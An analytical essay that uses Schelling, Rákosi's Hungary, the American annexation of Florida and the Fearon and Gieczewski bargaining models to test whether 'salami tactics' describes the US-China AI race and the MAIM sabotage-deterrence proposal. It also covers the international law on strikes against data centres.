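# Salami tactics and the AI race: where the comparison with territory fails

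## What are salami tactics, and how did they enter the debate about AI?

Salami tactics, or slicing, are a way of gaining an advantage over a rival through a series of steps, each too small to provoke serious retaliation. The name comes from Hungarian politics in the 1940s. Strategists now use it mostly for territorial gains, such as patrols that go a little further out each month, a border fence that is gradually moved forward, or a reef that is built up into an airstrip. Since 2025, some analysts have applied the idea to artificial intelligence. They worry that one country could build a decisive lead in AI so gradually that no single step would justify an attack by a rival.

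The best-known account of how salami tactics work comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist and one of the main theorists of nuclear deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling (1966) imagines a boy whose parents have told him not to go in the water. The boy sits at the edge and dangles his feet, and he can fairly say that he is not "in". If nobody objects, he stands up, which makes him no wetter. Then he wades along at the same depth, and later goes somewhat deeper, arguing that it evens out because he keeps coming back. Before long his parents are shouting to him to stay where they can see him.

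The boy never did anything very different from what his parents had just tolerated. Swimming out to sea plainly broke their rule and wet feet hardly mattered, but nobody had settled the cases in between. Schelling thought that most commitments between states have similarly unclear limits. Some governments leave them unclear on purpose. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the American response to an attack on Quemoy, a Nationalist-held island just off the Chinese mainland, would depend on whether the attack looked like part of an assault on Taiwan. More often, nobody could define the limit fully even if they wanted to. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers stray across its border, so there is some level of trespass below which the commitment does not apply, and usually neither side knows exactly where that level is.

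A rival can stop one convoy, or fly over a border once, and plead an accident or an overzealous officer if it meets resistance. If it meets none, it does the same thing again on a larger scale, with the earlier incident as a precedent. The method suits cases where no sharp line separates a minor trespass from a major affront, because the intruder can then increase the pressure gradually, without the sudden challenge that would trigger the promised response. Analysts of AI later took up this condition, the absence of a sharp line.

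Schelling thought the tactic could be beaten. The Soviet Union built up its position in Cuba bit by bit until the United States would tolerate no more in 1962, and he suspected that the Korean War began as an incident that its planners hoped would be too small to provoke an American response. Uncertainty about what will provoke a response also discourages the intruder, because loopholes are less inviting when the defender is known to react occasionally even when it doesn't have to.

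### From Budapest to the South China Sea

The phrase "salami tactics" comes from Mátyás Rákosi, who led Hungary's Communists after the Second World War. He used it to describe how his party cut its opponents out of the rival Smallholders' Party in slices. *How we took over Hungary* (Rákosi, 1952), a lecture he gave to party members in February of that year, explains how the Communists, who won 17 per cent of the vote in November 1945, beat the Smallholders, who won 56. The Communists still asked for the interior ministry and got it. In March 1946 they and their allies brought more than 40,000 workers onto the streets of Budapest, and the Smallholders agreed to expel 21 of their own deputies. More expulsions followed, then arrests for conspiracy. In 1947 the Smallholder prime minister resigned while on holiday in Switzerland and stayed there.

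He described the same method in economic policy. Before making each demand, the Communists judged the likely reaction and, where they could, began with a modest demand so that the other side would not mobilise. They first asked only for government control over the banks, and later asked for the largest banks to be nationalised. They nationalised industry in the same gradual way, in four or five phases over several years. TIME reported his account in 1952 and quoted him as saying that it was "like cutting up a salami, thin slice after thin slice".

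Rákosi's party took power in Hungary gradually, except that it controlled the state security service from the first day and refused to share it. The Soviet army was in the country throughout, so the Smallholders had no real chance of winning if they chose to fight over a small loss.

Historians have also doubted how much of a plan there was. Mazower (1998), in *Did Salami Tactics Really Happen?*, an extract from his history of twentieth-century Europe, *Dark Continent*, argues that commentators later imposed the idea on muddled and opportunistic events. Rákosi, speaking to supporters in 1952, had good reason to present improvisation as strategy. But the image was already in use in Budapest soon after the events. Popik, in *Salami Tactics*, an online dictionary entry, reprints a magazine quotation from June 1947 in which people in the city say that Rákosi "has eaten the last of the salami".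 So contemporaries did notice that power was being taken step by step. It is harder to establish whether anyone had planned all the steps in advance, and the same difficulty arises with AI.

Writers on international politics used the term "salami tactics" loosely for decades. *Salami Tactics* (Maass, 2021) defined it as the repeated use of limited faits accomplis to gain influence in a competitive arena, at an adversary's expense, without provoking major retaliation. A fait accompli is a change that one side makes without the other's consent, which the other must then accept or try to reverse. Russia's seizure of Crimea is an example.

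Maass defines salami tactics by four features. The first is an enduring rivalry, in which each side counts the other's gains as its own losses. He therefore excludes China's recovery of Hong Kong, which he regards as an isolated episode. The second is a fait accompli, in which one side changes the situation and the rival must escalate to restore it. Third, the change must be small enough that the rival would lose more by reversing it than it would gain. Fourth, there must be a prospect of repetition. The state needs no master plan, since it may simply take the opportunities that early success creates. A state that tries one slice in the hope of more has used salami tactics even if the rival stops it there.

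His current examples are China's patrols and construction around the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and Russia's conduct in Georgia, where it detached two regions and has since quietly moved border fences outward. He also identifies five conditions that make the method attractive to governments, one of which is that the other side would lose a lot by retaliating.

### Threats that stop and threats that undo

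Whether slicing succeeds depends on what the defender has threatened to do and when. A state draws a red line when it leads others to believe, explicitly or implicitly, that it will respond if they cross a certain limit. President Kennedy drew one on television in October 1962, when he said the United States would treat any nuclear missile fired from Cuba at a country in the western hemisphere as a Soviet attack on the United States.

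A red line serves deterrence, the use of a threat to keep someone from starting something. In Schelling's example, a driver parks across a road and need do nothing more, and the other driver has to decide whether to crash. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, is the use of threats or pressure to make someone stop or undo what they are already doing. In June 1945, French troops had occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against Allied wishes. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until the troops left, and they did. Compellence is generally harder because the side making the threat has to move first and often has to keep up the pressure until the other gives way, so it needs a form of pressure it can endure itself. A successful slice pushes the defender from deterrence into compellence. A warning might have been enough before the reef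 was built up, but afterwards somebody has to make the builders leave.

A preventive attack is one that a state launches because it expects the balance of power to shift against it. The standard example is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 to keep Iraq from getting a nuclear weapon. Preventive attack enters the AI debate through the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a superiority so large that rivals could no longer resist effectively. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) think it far from clear that AI could give any country such an advantage, since it would have to reduce the harm from nuclear retaliation to a bearable level. But they argue that the fear of one may be enough to prompt an attack, because a government that believed its rival was about to gain the power to destroy it might accept even a risk of nuclear war to prevent that. In *The Risks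 of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider a preventive war over AI unlikely in absolute terms. They find that a state is more likely to fight to keep its own monopoly on human-level AI than to stop a rival from getting one.

### What there is to gain in AI, and the plan to sabotage it

An advantage in AI has several parts, which do not advance together. They are specialised chips and the data centres that house them; algorithms, the methods developers use to turn computing power into capable systems; trained models, which are very large files of numbers; the people who know how to make the next model; and use across the economy and in the armed forces. A laboratory can have the best model in the world while its country's army gets little from it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum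 and Dung, 2026) cites sceptics who stress how slowly brilliant ideas pass through procurement and production. Governments are trying to speed up this process. Patell and Guest mention the American defence department's awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with a ceiling of 200 million dollars.

The argument about slicing began with a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. By superintelligence they mean AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. They expect that no great power would let a rival come close to having it alone, and that other states would sabotage any bid for AI dominance before it succeeded. The sabotage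 would escalate from covert tampering with training runs to open cyberattacks, then physical strikes on data centres, and finally hostilities beyond AI. If every state knows this, they argue, the threat can deter the bid. Their main red line is an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War, but Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM relies on preemption, not retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

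This difference is why gradual progress causes trouble. A government that has promised to answer a nuclear strike knows when to act because missiles are in the air, but one that has promised to disable a rival's AI project must choose the moment itself, before it has been attacked. It must also be able to explain that choice to its generals, its allies and the rival.

### Slicing enters the argument

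*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, an April 2025 paper by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, lists seven things that made nuclear deterrence effective and argues that most of them are missing or doubtful in the case of AI. The first is a clear red line. A country could live with its rival's possession of nuclear weapons and respond only to their launch. AI development, Wildeford and Delaney write, has "no equivalent of an unmistakable 'nuclear strike'", and so MAIM suffers from a "salami slicing problem". They ask what level of development China should treat as too much if the United States moves gradually towards superintelligence.

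The same month, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned of the dangers of superhuman AI, published a similar criticism. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) starts from a checklist for successful deterrence, which includes the conditions that nobody can take the unwanted action without crossing the red line and that the deterring side can monitor the line. MIRI contrasts these conditions with the salami tactics familiar from Ukraine and Taiwan, in which an aggressor edges forward so that the defender can never quite justify saying that the line has been crossed. It also argues that the help AI gives to AI researchers will grow smoothly, so there will be no obvious point at which assisted research becomes full recursion, with AIs building their own successors. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a huge fleet of AIs doing this would be noticeable enough, and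 that a red line need not be exact to deter.

The fullest version appeared in December 2025 in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (Delaney, 2025). Delaney reduces the argument for MAIM to three premises: that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone developed superintelligence, that China would then resort to sabotage, and that the United States would back down in response. He gives these probabilities of about 70, 60 and 60 per cent, each conditional on the ones before, so the chance that sabotage or the threat of it will delay American AI by six months or more is roughly one in four. He lists slicing among the reasons to doubt that China would act. The United States might slowly enlarge its stock of computing power and the size of its training runs, so that China never sees a sudden jump that would prompt it to intervene. Delaney says he does not endorse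 every consideration he lists, and he offers replies to this one, including that the United States would learn from early, small-scale sabotage where China's limits were.

These texts conflate two claims that need different evidence. The first is that AI progress is gradual. Wildeford and Delaney's version needs only this claim, since in it the United States simply keeps developing AI and China cannot find the right point to object. The second is that gradualness is a tactic used against a rival. Delaney suggests this when he writes that the United States may *use* salami slicing. It would be true only if someone in Washington had China's threshold in mind and kept the pace below it.

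The leading country is using salami tactics if it would have gone faster had no rival been watching. A government would be doing so if it could afford one enormous training run but split it into four unremarkable ones to avoid alarming Beijing. A company that adds chips as quickly as it can buy them and find the electricity is simply growing gradually. Neither Delaney nor MIRI points to a case of deliberate splitting. Delaney also notes that he treats the United States as a single decision-maker for simplicity, although private companies make many of the key decisions about AI. This simplification barely affects the claim that progress is gradual, but it matters a good deal for the claim about tactics, because someone has to choose a tactic. Mazower's doubt about Hungary applies here too, since a series of small advances can look like a scheme to the losing side.

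The distinction also changes what a worried rival should do. If American progress is merely gradual, China faces a competitor that grows stronger year by year. Rendall and colleagues note that writers since Thucydides have treated uneven growth, and the shifts in power that follow, as a cause of war. This can happen without any trickery by the growing state. China then has to decide how much American growth it can accept. If the gradualness is deliberate, American planners will exploit that decision. Wherever China reveals its limit, they will stop just short of it and look for the next small step.

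Either way, the comparison with territory must account for three differences. First, states build their AI largely at home. A country that occupies a reef changes something beyond its own borders, but a country that builds a data centre on its own soil has, on the face of it, taken nothing from anyone, and it is not obvious whose consent it needed. Second, AI gains are hard to see. Satellite pictures show an airstrip, but nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and Rendall and colleagues describe existing assessments of its capabilities as imprecise and often inaccurate. Third, the gains are partly shared. Two countries can use the same algorithm, though they cannot both hold the same hill, and Wildeford and Delaney think China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted one.

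## Why does slicing work on territory?

Suppose a country's soldiers land on an uninhabited islet that a neighbouring government regards as its own. That government can let them stay, but then it loses the islet and perhaps invites another landing. Or it can try to remove them, which may fail, may lead to losses of lives and trade, and carries some risk of a larger war.

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass compares retaliating with giving way. The defender should give way when it would lose more by retaliating than the value of the influence, present and future, that it can expect to save. A higher chance of failure lowers that expected value. Suppose an islet is worth 2 units to the defender, and the further losses it fears are worth another 3. If an attempt to retake the islet has a 40 per cent chance of success, it saves 2 units on average. The defender should then give way if it would lose more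 than 2 units by retaliating, even though 5 are at stake.

The landing shifts the decision whether to risk a fight from the neighbour to the defender. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, whom Maass quotes, write that "the former defender is now the potential challenger." If a war follows, the defender will have started it over an islet.

A challenger may expect retaliation, military or otherwise, and go ahead anyway. When Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, President Obama ruled out war, but the United States and the European Union imposed sanctions. Russia's prime minister put their cost at more than 100 billion dollars by the end of 2015. Maass thinks Putin probably expected a smaller cost and judged Crimea worth it because nobody was likely to take it back.

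### Florida, 1810–1819

Maass lists five conditions that make a state more likely to try salami tactics. Its rival would suffer heavily from retaliating, the rival would probably fail to reverse the grab, and the state can make the grab with little effort or loss. The state also expects to make further grabs and to be able to calm its rival's fear of them. His main historical example is the American annexation of Florida.

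In 1810 Florida belonged to Spain, and the United States wanted it mainly for the river mouths along the Gulf coast, through which American farmers shipped their goods. President James Madison sent an agent into West Florida to encourage a revolt. Rebels took the Spanish fort at Baton Rouge that September, and a month later Madison announced that the United States was annexing the district. In March 1812 another of his agents, George Mathews, gathered 70 Georgians and nine Floridians, who called themselves "Patriots" and seized a border town and Amelia Island in East Florida. Mobile surrendered to the Americans in April 1813. In 1818 General Andrew Jackson, whose orders were to deal with the Seminoles, took every remaining Spanish fort except St Augustine. The following year Spain signed a treaty ceding Florida to the United States.

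Spain was too weak to fight for Florida, and retaliating would have put the rest of its American empire at risk. A civil war had left the country exhausted, and rebels were winning in Buenos Aires, Venezuela and Chile. In October 1818 the British foreign secretary, Lord Castlereagh, got the European powers to agree to refuse Spain military help. Two months later the American secretary of state, John Quincy Adams, threatened to recognise the new Latin American republics.

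Spain could not easily have restored its old position, because the Americans had attacked Spanish authority itself and little of it was left once the forts had fallen. Adams warned the Spanish negotiator, Luis de Onís, that if they did not settle soon, Spain would no longer have Florida to give. All this took the United States very little effort. Madison began with one man and then relied mostly on local rebels and frontier militias. Jackson took more than 1,000 men into Florida, but the garrisons at St Marks and Pensacola surrendered without a fight.

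Madison and his successor, James Monroe, also tried hard to look harmless. They blamed each intrusion on private adventurers or disobedient officers. When Britain protested about Amelia Island, Madison disowned Mathews, but he told the governor of Georgia not to make the Patriots hand anything back. Monroe rebuked Jackson so convincingly that Onís believed the general had acted on his own. The Americans also offered a firm border with Spanish Mexico, and Spain came to see this as the best it could get. The reassurance proved unreliable. Six years after the United States had renounced Texas in the treaty, Adams, by then president, told his envoy to ask Mexico about moving the border. By the end of the 1840s the United States had annexed everything from Texas to California.

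The last two of these conditions conflict. The challenger has to expect further gains while its rival believes there will be few, and each new slice makes that harder to believe. Maass accepts that a state which grabs too often and too openly will start to look insatiable, and that its rival may then decide to make real sacrifices to stop it. This risk limits slicing, though Spain was in no state to make such sacrifices.

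Maass chose the case because it fits his definition well, so it illustrates the conditions more than it tests them. The small size of the slices also may not have mattered much to Spain, which let Jackson's campaign pass even though it was a large one. The small steps may have done more to avoid opposition from others. Britain was watching, and the Senate narrowly defeated a move to seize Florida outright during the War of 1812.

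### How often states take land this way

Better evidence comes from political scientist Dan Altman's data on territorial seizures. Maass reports Altman's finding that since the First World War, states have gained land by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threat. One likely reason is that a threat works only if the other government publicly hands land to the state bullying it, while after a fait accompli the government that lost the land only has to do nothing.

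Altman (2020), in *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945*, found that attempts to conquer whole states declined after the Second World War, while attempts to take parts of them remained far more common than earlier studies had recognised. Before 1945, a challenger often started a war and then occupied a large territory. Now it more often seizes a small area first and then tries to avoid a war. Challengers increasingly pick places with few inhabitants and no garrison, though Altman still calls this a calculated gamble.

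The gamble sometimes fails. Altman's *Taking Territory* (2026) draws on 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a summary from the research centre where he was once a postdoctoral fellow. He shows that miscalculated faits accomplis set off many of the wars since 1945, and finds that the motives often involve image, domestic politics and the ambitions of military officers. Altman and Lee had already argued in *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (2022) that the material or ethnic value of the land explains little, and that people more often seize territory to be seen seizing it.

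This makes the data harder to use as evidence for salami tactics. They record seizures, so a state that takes one island and stops looks the same as a state that has cut its first slice. If an officer took the island to advance his career, a second slice may never have been planned. The nine-to-one figure shows that states which gain land usually do so by taking it and waiting to see what happens, but not how often they come back for more. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, adds that most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land, or covert infiltration. These are the places a defender can most easily bear to lose, as the theory predicts, so the record provides little evidence about slices of anything valuable.

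Altman's finding about garrisons fits Maass's advice to defenders. Maass thinks they should rely less on threats to retake land and more on making it hard to take, so that the challenger has to decide whether to start the shooting. He gives the example of the battalions NATO decided in 2016 to send to Poland and the Baltic states, which he thinks are most useful if they strengthen local defences rather than merely acting as a tripwire.

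### Why a defender keeps yielding

A government might understandably give up one islet, but it is harder to see why it would keep giving up land when it can tell where the series is heading and each piece makes the other side stronger. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this problem mathematically and finds that a defender who foresees the outcome may still yield to the end.

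In the model, two states divide a stretch of land. State 1 holds a share x and state 2 holds 1 − x. In each period state 1 imposes a new division, and state 2 either accepts it or goes to war. Whoever wins the war gets all the land for good. State 1's chance of winning is p(x), where x is the share it held in the previous period, because it has not yet had time to turn its latest gain into military strength. A war harms state 2 by an amount c, on a scale where holding all the land for one period is worth 1. Both states give the next period a weight of δ, so if δ is 0.9, a benefit in that period counts for nine-tenths of the same benefit now.

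In the simplest case, p(x) = x, so a state with half the land has an even chance of winning. Assume too that state 2 is risk-neutral, meaning it values an even chance of all the land as much as half the land for certain. Let δ be 0.9 and c be 1. Holding all the land forever is then worth 10, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10.

Suppose each side starts with half the land and state 1 takes another one per cent of the total. If state 2 fights at once, it has an even chance of winning 10 and loses 1 by fighting, so fighting is worth 4. If it accepts the loss and fights in the next period instead, it holds 49 per cent of the land until then, which is worth 0.49. It then has a 49 per cent chance of winning 10, minus the 1 lost by fighting. That is worth 3.9, or 3.51 when discounted by a tenth. The total is again 4, so state 2 gains nothing by fighting now and accepts. If state 1 had taken two per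 cent, accepting would have been worth only 3.9, and state 2 would have fought.

In general, fighting now is worth (1 − x)/(1 − δ) − c to state 2. Accepting a slice of size s and fighting one period later is worth (1 − x − s)/(1 − δ) − δc. The two are equal when

s = c(1 − δ)²

and this is the most that state 1 can take without a war. What state 2 gets for its land is delay. Putting off a war that costs 1 for one period is worth 0.1, and losing one per cent of the land for ever also costs 0.1.

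The same calculation gives the same result in the next period, so state 1 takes another one per cent. At that rate it goes from half the land to all of it in about 50 periods without a war. It could take slightly less time, because once state 2 is down to its last tenth, it would lose at least as much by fighting as it could expect to win. Fearon remarks that at some point a state in this position prefers to disappear without a fight.

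State 2 foresees all of this from the start, which makes the slices thinner but does not stop them. If land had no effect on military strength, state 1 could take ten per cent at once but could then get no more. Because land does add strength, state 2 resists harder, and state 1 needs ten periods to take that much, but it then continues taking more. The slices are thicker if state 2 has more to lose from war, at two per cent each when c is 2. A more patient state 2 gives up less each time. With δ at 0.95 and c back at 1, each slice is a quarter of one per cent, and the whole process takes about 200 periods.

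Slicing does not always continue until one state has all the land. How far it goes depends on how much a little extra land improves a state's chances in war. Suppose it matters only half as much as in the simple case, so a state with 60 per cent of the land has a 55 per cent chance of winning. With the other numbers unchanged, Fearon's formula gives a stable border where state 1 has 70 per cent. State 2 then has only 30 per cent of the land but still has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war, so it will not give up any more. If extra land matters more than in the simple case, small gains snowball and the state that starts out ahead eventually takes all or nearly all of the other's land.

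### The river

In the model so far, there is no war because state 1 can always find a slice small enough for state 2 to accept. That stops being true if p(x) jumps. Fearon imagines a river halfway between two capitals. Both states are fairly safe while each holds its own bank, but an army that crosses can quickly conquer the rest.

Suppose state 1 has become better at turning land into military strength, so that with the border at the river it has a 70 per cent chance of winning a war. δ is still 0.9, and each side loses 1 by fighting. Fighting is worth 6 to state 1, while keeping half the land for ever is worth 5, so state 1 is what Fearon calls dissatisfied and wants more. But if state 2 gives up even a few metres on its own side of the river, it will certainly lose any later war. State 2 therefore fights, because fighting now is worth 2 to it and yielding is worth at most the 0.5 it gets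 from one last period of peace.

Both states would have done better with a deal. If state 1 had taken 65 per cent and stopped there for good, it would have had 6.5 and state 2 would have had 3.5. But state 1 cannot bind itself to stop, because once it is over the river it can take everything, and both states know this.

The jump alone is not enough to cause a war. If the two states were evenly matched at the river, state 1 would prefer half the land in peace to an even chance in a costly war, and the border would not move. According to Fearon, war comes when there is a jump and power is already moderately out of balance, so that one side would rather fight than keep what it has.

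### What a defender gives away by giving way

In this model, each state knows how much a war would harm the other, so neither miscalculates, and state 1 learns nothing when state 2 accepts a slice. Real challengers have to guess, which is presumably why so many of the faits accomplis Altman studied ended in war. When a defender lets a challenger take a reef, the challenger learns that the defender was not willing to fight for it, and may conclude that the defender would not fight for the next one either. Maass notes that even a failed grab can reveal what the rival cares about.

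*Noisy Screening and Brinkmanship* (Gieczewski 2023) starts from a result by the economist Jean Tirole, which shows that a challenger who learns this need not ask for more. In a simple example, the challenger makes a demand in every period, and the defender accepts demands up to some limit and otherwise breaks off for good. The challenger thinks the limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. Its best demand is 5, which succeeds half the time, for an average of 2.5. If the defender accepts, the challenger knows the limit is between 5 and 10. Asking for 6 would then succeed four times out of five, for an average of 4.8, but asking for 5 again would get it 5 for certain, so it does not raise its demand. Ruling out the defenders who would refuse 5 does not make a higher demand any safer relative to 5, because those defenders would have refused the higher demand too.

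Gieczewski then lets the defender's willingness to accept a demand vary slightly from one period to the next, perhaps because of domestic politics, in a way the challenger cannot see. After a run of acceptances at 5, the challenger can be fairly sure that the limit is not right at 5, because the defender would have broken off in a less tolerant period by now. A slightly higher demand leads to a break only if the limit is very close and the defender is less tolerant than usual in that period. For a small enough increase, that risk is tiny compared with the gain, so the challenger raises the demand, and later does so again for the same reason. Demands rise gradually, sometimes with a sudden large jump, until the defender breaks off.

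Gieczewski explains salami tactics differently from Fearon. In Fearon's model, the defender yields because it is growing weaker, and it can disappear without a war. In Gieczewski's model, the defender never weakens, and the challenger presses on until it finds the limit, much as the Soviet Union did in Cuba. This result depends on how much the defender thinks about the future, and Gieczewski proves it for a defender who ignores the future entirely. A defender who looks ahead may treat even a small increase as a sign that much worse is coming and break off early, and a challenger who expects that may hold back.

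### What slicing needs from land

Slicing works on land partly because somebody already holds it, and other governments usually know who. President Jefferson claimed that the United States had bought West Florida from France in the Louisiana Purchase, but France would not support the claim, and Spain still governed the territory. Madison therefore had to take it from Spain, clearly without Spain's consent.

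People can also find and measure a border. In Fearon's model, both states know exactly how much land each holds, and state 2 learns of every grab before state 1 has gained any military strength from it. State 2 can therefore weigh the lost land against the harm of a war while its odds of winning are unchanged. Even when Russian troops in Georgia moved fences at night, they became notorious for it among the people who lived nearby.

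Any land state 1 gains comes from state 2, so it strengthens one army and weakens the other. States can also grow stronger without taking land from anyone, but the model leaves that out.

Finally, slicing depends on the challenger being free to choose how much to take. A patrol can advance a hundred metres, or fifty, and a government unsure of its rival's patience can try ten. If land in the worked example could change hands only in lumps of a quarter of the total, giving up one lump would leave state 2 with land worth at most 2.5. Fighting is worth 4, so state 2 would fight. State 1 would rather have half the land in peace than an even chance in a costly war, so it would leave the border alone.

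## Does building AI at home take anything from a defender?

When a state seizes an islet, the islet's owner loses it. If slicing means gaining at a rival's expense, then training a larger model in Texas counts as slicing only if China loses something too. Legally, China loses nothing, because the data centre belongs to the company that built it.

The United Nations Charter of 1945 treats using force differently from preparing to use it. Article 2(4) bars members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. Landing troops on a neighbour's islet breaks this rule, but training a model at home does not, however capable the model is. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". A government that has lost an islet can at least argue that such an attack has occurred, whereas a government watching a rival train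 a model has no attack to cite.

Article 2(4) also covers threats. A government that promises to bomb a rival's data centres unless training stops is threatening force, so the upper steps of the MAIM escalation that Hendrycks and colleagues describe are hard to reconcile with the Charter even if nobody ever takes them. The Charter does allow the Security Council to declare a danger short of an attack a threat to the peace and order military action against it. But any of the five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto that decision. A member must abstain from Council votes on the peaceful settlement of its own dispute, but a permanent member can still veto the use of force in that dispute.

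The International Court of Justice addressed military build-ups in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had armed and trained rebels against Nicaragua's government and argued, among other justifications, that Nicaragua's excessive military build-up proved its aggressive intent. The judges declined to consider whether this was true, because they held that international law has no rules limiting any sovereign state's armaments except those the state itself has accepted, "by treaty or otherwise". They had also just held that no rule of customary law stopped a state from coordinating its foreign policy with another's, whatever effect Nicaragua's alliances had on the military balance.

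No state has a legal right to a particular balance of power. If a government may build as many tanks as it likes, it may certainly train a model that also writes software and answers medical questions. Limits come from consent, as they did for Iran's nuclear programme and the Rhineland. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives an idea of how much states would have to agree to. Its parties would recognise the development of superintelligence anywhere as a threat to them all, accept that self-defence may require pre-emptive action, and agree in advance not to treat protective measures, such as sanctions, as aggression.

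### Imminent attack and imminent power

The judges in the Nicaragua case did not decide whether a state may respond in self-defence to an imminent attack, because neither side had raised the question. Many lawyers think it may. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, two American legal scholars, accept this right in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, but they find China's AI development extremely unlikely to qualify as an imminent armed attack or a use of force. They therefore think the United States cannot respond to it in self-defence.

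Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see a rival with sole access to superintelligence as an "imminent threat" to their existence. The law of self-defence requires an attack to be imminent, but they apply the word to a capability that a rival is about to acquire. Israel made a similar argument for bombing the Osirak reactor, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid.

Corn and Jensen doubt that data poisoning, a quieter form of sabotage that corrupts the data an AI system learns from, would amount to a use of force. As with espionage, no rule forbids sabotage as such. It becomes unlawful intervention if it is coercive, for instance if it is meant to dictate another state's choices on matters that state has the right to decide for itself.

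An American agency that secretly slowed down a Chinese laboratory might stay within the law. If it also let Beijing know that it would continue until the laboratory closed, the sabotage would look much more like coercion. This is awkward for MAIM, because deterrence only works if the other government knows about the threat. The same reasoning applies to Chinese sabotage of American laboratories.

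Some lawyers think the law is defective because it doesn't address peacetime preparation for war. Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, argues for rules on just preparation, because peacetime design choices in military software can later lead soldiers to break the laws of war. Such rules would govern how states prepare. They might require a government to design a targeting system differently, but they would not entitle a rival to demand a smaller American lead in AI.

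### Guarding a border and stopping a laboratory

A state might decide to use force anyway, but threats work differently against a laboratory than at a border. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling takes the national boundary as a rough dividing line between threats that everyone believes and threats that a government has to work to make believable. Nobody doubts that a country will fight for its own soil, which helps the defender in a dispute over land but helps the builder in a dispute over AI built at home. The United States would obviously defend data centres in Virginia, whereas China would have to convince people that it was prepared to attack them.

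Suppose China wants American companies to stop training more powerful models. A state guarding a border can prepare its defenses and wait indefinitely for an intruder to make the first move. But the American companies are already training. Schelling notes that a threat meant to stop something already under way is much like compellence, so China might have to act first.

China would also have to set a deadline, because without one, in Schelling's phrase, "tomorrow never comes". The deadline would have to give the companies enough time to comply but not enough to finish the model.

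Then China has to say how much restraint is enough. A country that objects to spy flights over its territory can demand that there be none. Schelling contrasts this with support for insurgents, which is so complex and hard to observe that even "none at all" is ambiguous. AI development is more like support for insurgents. China could object to all training, to training above a certain size, or only to AI systems that design their successors. It could instead demand a result, such as that the United States never obtain superintelligence, but Schelling warns that compliance with such demands is usually arguable and often visible only in retrospect.

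A threat also needs an assurance, since the other side must believe that it will be better off if it complies. A soldier who tells an enemy to move back a mile must convince him that he will not then demand a second mile. China would have to convince Washington that it would make no further demands and, presumably, that Chinese laboratories would not use the pause to overtake American ones. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, argue that a government that halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival has sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope that the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is still useful, because the builder has to spend money on protection instead of research. They also suggest tying the threat to especially risky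 methods, so that the builder can avoid it by choosing safer ones.

Even a government that wanted to give way would find it embarrassing. A country that holds back from an invasion can say it never planned one, but if Washington closed its leading AI laboratories after a Chinese ultimatum, everyone would know why. Schelling suggests that vague or private demands can be easier to comply with, but a vague demand about AI makes it even less clear how much of their work the companies have to stop.

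His main example of successful compellence is the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had failed to deter the Soviet Union from sending missiles to Cuba and now had to get them out. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. It could not remove the missiles, but once the American ships were in place, they could wait for the Soviet government to decide whether its freighters would turn round. The blockade worked partly because those freighters had to cross open sea. If a country trains its models on chips that are already in its own buildings, a rival has no shipments to block.

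China also cannot use a garrison to force the other side to shoot first, as Maass advises for defending land. If a laboratory in California goes ahead with building AI, China must either use force first or accept the result.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that nobody has yet crossed their main red line, fully autonomous AI research, and that until somebody does, the threat is a deterrent. China would then not need a deadline, and would have somewhat less trouble saying how much is too much. But a company would cross this line inside its own building, without meeting the guards an invading army meets at a border. The defender would have to find out, decide whether to act, and then strike across a border.

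Hendrycks and Khoja add that sabotage can work even if nobody knows who did it. A state that secretly ruins a training run and makes no demand avoids most of the difficulties Schelling describes, because it does not need its rival to comply. But it has to repeat the sabotage each time the rival recovers.

Data centres are easy enough to hit. Connor Martin reports in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* that Ukrainian drones knocked out three belonging to the Russian internet company Yandex in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Ukraine was already at war with Russia, so it did not have to decide whether to start a war over them.

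### Who is the aggressor?

Rehman and colleagues call the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this confuses self-defence with aggression. They see the bid for total dominance as the unilateral and coercive act, and say other states could even consider it an act of war. A state that threatens sabotage, they argue, is only trying to preserve some balance of power. They accept that few people currently see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect norms to change as governments grasp the danger. They point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930.

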